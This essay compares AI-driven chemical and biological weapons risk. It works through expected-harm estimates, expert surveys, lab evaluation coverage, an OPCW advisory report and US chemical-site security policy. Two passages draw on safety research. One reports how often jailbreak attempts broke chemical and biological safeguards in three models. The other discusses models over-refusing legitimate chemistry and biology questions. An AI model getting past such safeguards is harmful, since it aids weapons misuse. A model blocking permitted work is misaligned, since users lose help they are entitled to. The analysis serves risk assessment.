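If AI is more likely to increase the frequency of chemical attacks than the scale of the worst ones, how much effort chemical risk deserves relative to biological risk depends partly on how one ranks risks. Risks are usually ranked by expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and to divide their efforts in proportion.

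### A comparison with invented numbers

In an example where all the numbers are invented, there is a 1-in-50 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 100 people, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deliberately started pandemic that kills 10 million. The expected deaths per year are 100 ÷ 50 = 2 from the chemical attack and 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 from the pandemic.

Expected deaths from chemical weapons and from the pandemic would be equal if the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 5 million, 500 times lower than the example assumes. Someone who thought the assumed chance was a hundred times too high would still expect ten pandemic deaths a year and rank biological risk first.

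The example leaves out small chemical attacks, which are the most common. Replacing its 2 deaths a year with the National Academies' higher figure for all chemical terrorism, about 30, narrows the gap from 500-fold to about 33-fold. A 1-in-50 chance of a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would narrow it to tenfold, but no terrorist chemical attack has come close to that size.

An AI company has more reason to care about the harm its models add than about the total. One design principle of OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early study of GPT-4, was to measure risk as improvement over existing resources. In the invented example, AI would add two expected deaths a year if it doubled the chance of the chemical attack, and ten if it raised the chance of the pandemic by just 1 per cent.

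AI adds as much to biological risk as to chemical risk if it raises the chance of a pandemic by 0.2 per cent. No experiment could detect an effect that small, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices could not reliably have detected even a doubling of their success rate. So anyone who thinks AI adds more to chemical risk has to believe that its biological effect is almost exactly zero, or that the chance of a deliberate pandemic was already negligible.

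Most of these inputs are unknown. No terrorist has ever caused a pandemic, so there is no record for estimating how likely one is, and the death toll would depend on the pathogen and the response. The frequency of small chemical attacks is the best-known number, but attacks that kill a hundred strangers are too rare to give a reliable rate. Any estimate of AI's effect on either risk is a guess.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, defends putting numbers on such risks anyway, because doing so shows how uncertain the overall risk is and which premises experts disagree on. The numbers can also help a company weigh a safeguard's costs against its benefits. The paper applies this approach to one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. It says even other biological threats,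 such as anthrax, need separate analysis, so its estimates can't be carried over to chemical weapons.

### What 272 experts were asked

Expert surveys might supply the missing probabilities. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. But the study can't show how the experts would rank chemical against biological misuse, because it puts both in a single category with nuclear weapons, explosives, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks.

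The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from this category within five years at more than 10 per cent, even with practical countermeasures in place. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could plausibly cause losses on that scale, but no serious model of a single chemical attack predicts anywhere near a million deaths. The high rating may therefore be due entirely to other threats in the category, such as cyberattacks.

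The level below catastrophic is no more informative, since it extends up to a million deaths and would group a chemical attack that killed 2,000 people with an epidemic that killed 900,000. Some weapons development also falls under a separate category for dangerous AI capabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. This warning is worth taking seriously because the panel gave all 24 risks, including environmental harm and inequality, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

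### The case against ranking by expected harm alone

The 500-fold gap in the example comes from multiplying a very large death toll by a very small probability that nobody can check. If the true probability is zero, the 1,000 expected deaths are fictitious, and money spent on preventing them could have prevented real poisonings. This is a fair complaint about false precision, but it does not justify treating the probability as zero, because the true probability could be higher than the estimate as well as lower.

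A more practical objection is that how much good the next dollar does depends on how neglected a risk is, as well as on its size. If $10 million spent on neglected chemical safeguards halved the chemical risk in the example, it would save one expected life a year. If ten teams were already working on biology, the same money might reduce the biological risk by only 0.05 per cent and save half an expected life a year. The money would then do more good in chemistry, even though the biological risk is 500 times as large. This argument supports hiring the first few chemists, but it gives much less support to equal budgets, because the easy gains in chemistry would run out too.

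Some of a developer's obligations also do not depend on how chemical risk ranks against biological risk. A company whose model materially helped someone kill sixty people could hardly excuse itself by saying that it had focused on preventing pandemics. California's law similarly sets a level of harm above which a developer must assess the risk, however many larger risks exist. On this view, developers must meet a minimum standard of care for chemical risk, and the ranking matters only for effort beyond that minimum.

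Counting injuries as well as deaths might narrow the gap between chemical and biological risk, because attacks such as the one in Tokyo injure far more people than they kill. But a severe pandemic injures people too, and no plausible weight on injuries would close a 500-fold gap.

Replacing expected harm with another measure could lower the priority of chemical risk relative to biological risk, although people who reject expected harm sometimes assume the reverse. A measure that gave extra weight to harms from which a society might not recover would put biological risk even further ahead. An event that killed 10 million people would overwhelm hospitals, and perhaps governments, in a way that 100,000 separate attacks with 100 deaths each, spread over centuries, would not.

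### Whether biological tests cover chemistry

Giving chemical risk a lower priority would matter less if work on biological risk already covered it. The blogger osint4cbrne, who wrote *Mind the Chemical Gap*, thinks it does not. The post points out that OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its joint biological and chemical category, which works only as long as models' abilities in the two fields stay close.

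The contents of the biological tests partly support this worry. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes virology questions so specialised that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent on those in their own subfields. Other tests cover cloning, biological sequences, laboratory protocols and the reading of scientific figures. Skill with figures and protocols might carry over to chemistry, but skill at cloning almost certainly does not. A high score on the whole set is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is good at chemistry, but it is a poor measure of how good.

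AI models are still tested on chemistry, though. Besides DualChem, osint4cbrne lists four public benchmarks that include chemical questions, the largest with more than 30,000 prompts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ranks biology first but still has a separate threshold for hazardous chemical knowledge, based on the score of human experts. According to osint4cbrne, the existing chemical tests all measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or will refuse to discuss it, so they don't measure uplift.

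Anthropic assessed chemistry separately for Claude Mythos 5.1, but on a small scale. An outside review of the company's evidence found that three experts had given feedback on whether the model provided uplift for chemical weapons. The reviewers still thought it unlikely that the model met CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. They also suspected that fewer than ten experts had taken part in all the human assessments combined, so the biological assessments may not have involved many more experts than the chemical ones.

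Three experts can easily miss a dangerous ability. If each had an even chance of noticing it and they worked independently, all three would miss it one time in eight, while ten experts would all miss it about one time in a thousand. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and to let outsiders check its conclusions, as it had done for some other kinds of risk.

### What the OPCW's advisers found

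The osint4cbrne blog claims that the OPCW shares its view. In March 2026 a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board published a report on AI, which the blog calls "the first treaty-level acknowledgement" that bundling chemistry with biology has a downside. If the OPCW had found chemistry undertested, that would be important evidence.

Neither the summaries nor the 16 recommendations in the OPCW working group's report include a finding that anyone has used biological results in place of chemical ones. The nearest passage discusses other researchers' analysis, which proposed tests to identify AI models that could significantly assist with high-consequence misuse. The working group observes that this analysis "focuses primarily on biological systems" and says that similar approaches may be relevant to companies that sell AI chemistry software. Here the group only suggests that chemistry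 borrow a method from biology.

The blog attributes its bluntest wording to "independent commentary on the report", but its source note dates that commentary to November 2025, four months before the report came out. Chemistry may well be undertested, as the three experts suggest, but the claim does not have the OPCW's authority behind it.

The working group's 15 members, drawn from the advisory board, universities and industry, thought AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They were especially concerned about specialised chemistry software and automated laboratories. They recommended that the OPCW keep track of the companies that sell such software, warn them about misuse and help governments recognise the signs of it.

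Better chatbot safeguards would not prevent misuse of the specialised tools, which are separate software. Some of these tools have little or no user verification. The working group suggested that vendors check users' identities and screen requests. The OPCW can encourage this but, as the group acknowledged, has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

### Whether the safeguards work as well for chemistry

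For general-purpose models, there is now some direct evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has separate benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. Each measures how often an attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds in obtaining help with that kind of weapon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives paired results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Attempts that broke chemical safeguards | Attempts that broke biological safeguards |
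|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Chemical safeguards broke less often than biological ones in all three models, and about half as often in GPT-6.2 Astra. One would expect the opposite if companies had built their filters for biology and neglected chemistry. Failure rates also differed more between developers than between subjects. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards failed about four times as often as Astra's, so for someone worried about chemical misuse, which company made a model may matter more than whether its policy puts biology first.

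These are only three of the 54 models on the two benchmarks, and the chemical attacks may have been easier to stop. A break rate also does not measure how much a successful answer would help an attacker. A model that is poor at chemistry could break often without doing harm, but a highly capable one might cause a disaster even if it rarely broke. Attackers can also try more than once, so many could succeed even if the break rate per attempt is low.

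Even so, the results weaken the claim that safeguards designed around biology fail to protect against chemical misuse. There is better evidence that chemistry is neglected in capability testing, which a company needs in order to decide how much protection its model requires. Gray Swan itself treats chemical and biological misuse as two of its four catastrophic risk areas, along with harmful manipulation and loss of control.

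### What wider safeguards cost

A developer may be able to add chemical weapons to an existing safeguard at little expense. A company that runs a classifier over every conversation needs more examples and more expert review, but not a second system. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already apply to both kinds of weapon. However, there is little public evidence on what the extra coverage costs, and it probably burdens users whose legitimate questions go unanswered more than it burdens the developer.

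Developers can measure how often safeguards block harmless requests. Scale AI built a benchmark called FORTRESS, with more than a thousand adversarial prompts written by experts, partly because safeguards "sometimes inadvertently prevent models from providing useful information". It gives each model one score for risky answers and another for refusing harmless requests. According to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, some models do badly on both, so refusing more often does not always make a model safer. The benchmark's weapons section draws on the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

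Researchers' published complaints come mainly from biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that refuse-first models disrupt legitimate research, and it quotes a bioengineer who in May 2026 called his daily experience of using frontier AI "one of frustration". LatchBio sells software to biologists and has an interest in fewer refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, also accepts that safety conflicts with usefulness. It found that models' scores changed from day to day, evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards, so any figure for the burden on users may soon be out of date.

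Filters could burden honest users more in chemistry than in biology, because so many people work with chemicals. GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security* cites a US Department of Homeland Security estimate that 96 per cent of American manufactured goods are made using chemicals. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions about hazardous chemicals, ten of them from would-be poisoners. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly blocked only 0.5 per cent of the rest would refuse about 5,000 honest questions. Some might come from people trying to deal with a spill, and a refusal could put them in danger.

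Restricting the filter to warfare agents would avoid most of this. But the least burdensome chemical safeguard would then cover only the weapons terrorists use least often. Extending it to industrial chemicals would inconvenience far more people for less benefit.

### How the American government ranks the risk

In the United States, the priority given to terrorism as a whole has changed more than the ranking of chemical against biological terrorism. A National Academies committee found in 2024 that the country's highest-level strategies had shifted from terrorism towards competition with powers such as China and Russia. None of the four top priorities in the 2022 National Defense Strategy directly mentions terrorism.

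The committee expected this shift to reduce funding for countering terrorist use of unconventional weapons, although it could not tell by how much or when. It did not say the shift was wrong, but it worried that sudden cuts would destroy useful abilities and wanted new risk assessments first. In mid-2023, DHS was still using a chemical defence strategy from December 2019.

The committee could not reliably determine how the government divided its money between chemical and biological threats because the documents it reviewed had too little budget detail, particularly for offices that handle both. The committee concluded that the government needed to distinguish between the two in order to balance them. The same problem arises at AI companies that put chemical and biological risks in a single category.

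One difference in official U.S. policy suggests that chemical risk ranks below biological risk. The National Academies committee found no explicit U.S. threat to punish terrorists who use chemical weapons, although such threats exist for nuclear and biological weapons. This omission is weak evidence of what the government would do after an attack, but it fits the view that officials consider chemical terrorism the least serious of the three.

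### Chemical sites or AI models

The United States used to have a program aimed at the chemical danger that is hardest to dismiss, the deliberate release or theft of industrial stocks. DHS established the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. The program required about 3,200 high-risk facilities, roughly 7 per cent of the 45,000 American facilities with hazardous chemicals, to meet 18 security standards and undergo inspections. Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023. Murray, the official in charge of the program at the time, writes in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that this left the country without a regulatory program for chemical security for the first time in 15 years.

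The program had not returned by September 2026, when the GAO published its report. The National Academies committee had urged Congress to reauthorize it immediately. Industry groups and a bipartisan group in Congress also wanted it back, according to the trade publication 3E. The two main divisions responsible for chemical security had 214 active staff dedicated to it in September 2024 and 52 a year later. The agency still offers voluntary training and advice, but it has ended or greatly reduced most of its visits to facilities.

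One cheap part of the lapsed program checked about 500,000 people with access to sensitive areas against the government's terrorist watchlist. It cost the agency about $500,000 a year and found 13 people on the list in about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, though being on a watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack. Companies cannot do these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. The GAO recommended that the department find a way to offer voluntary checks, but the department refused.

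The program as a whole cost much more. In an amendment to a homeland security spending bill, Representative Andrew Garbarino proposed $70 million to administer it, or about $22,000 for each high-risk facility. This does not include what the companies would spend on security.

Whether that money would do more good than AI safeguards depends on how much AI adds to chemical risk. In the invented example, chemical attacks cause two expected deaths a year without AI. If AI increased this by 10 per cent, perfect safeguards on every model would save 0.2 lives a year, while site security that stopped a tenth of all attacks would save 0.22. If AI doubled the risk, perfect safeguards would save two lives a year and the same site security only 0.4. So anyone who thinks AI adds little because the chemicals are already available has more reason to favour protecting the chemicals.

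Site security also works against attackers who use open-weight models or no AI at all, and it protects the large stocks that could cause the worst disasters. The National Academies committee also recommended replacing hazardous chemicals with safer ones where possible, which would prevent accidents as well as attacks. But these measures don't protect sites in other countries, and they do little to stop people who make their own poison or buy a small amount legally.

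It is also unclear how much CFATS achieved. Officials told the GAO that inspections had found serious security problems and that the end of the watchlist checks had left a significant gap. But they had not assessed the effects of ending the program, and the GAO judged the surviving inspection data too unreliable to analyse. DHS officials said that weaponised chemicals could at worst have "the equivalent impact of a nuclear explosion", but the GAO report gives no calculation to support the comparison. The department had earlier used models to estimate that a release at the most dangerous site would kill fewer than 10,000 people.

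An AI company can't guard a chemical plant, so it only has to decide how to divide its own testing and safeguards. Governments have to weigh safeguards on AI models against security at chemical facilities. They are asking developers to assess chemical risks in their models, while in the United States, facilities that hold the chemicals no longer have to meet a federal anti-terrorism standard.
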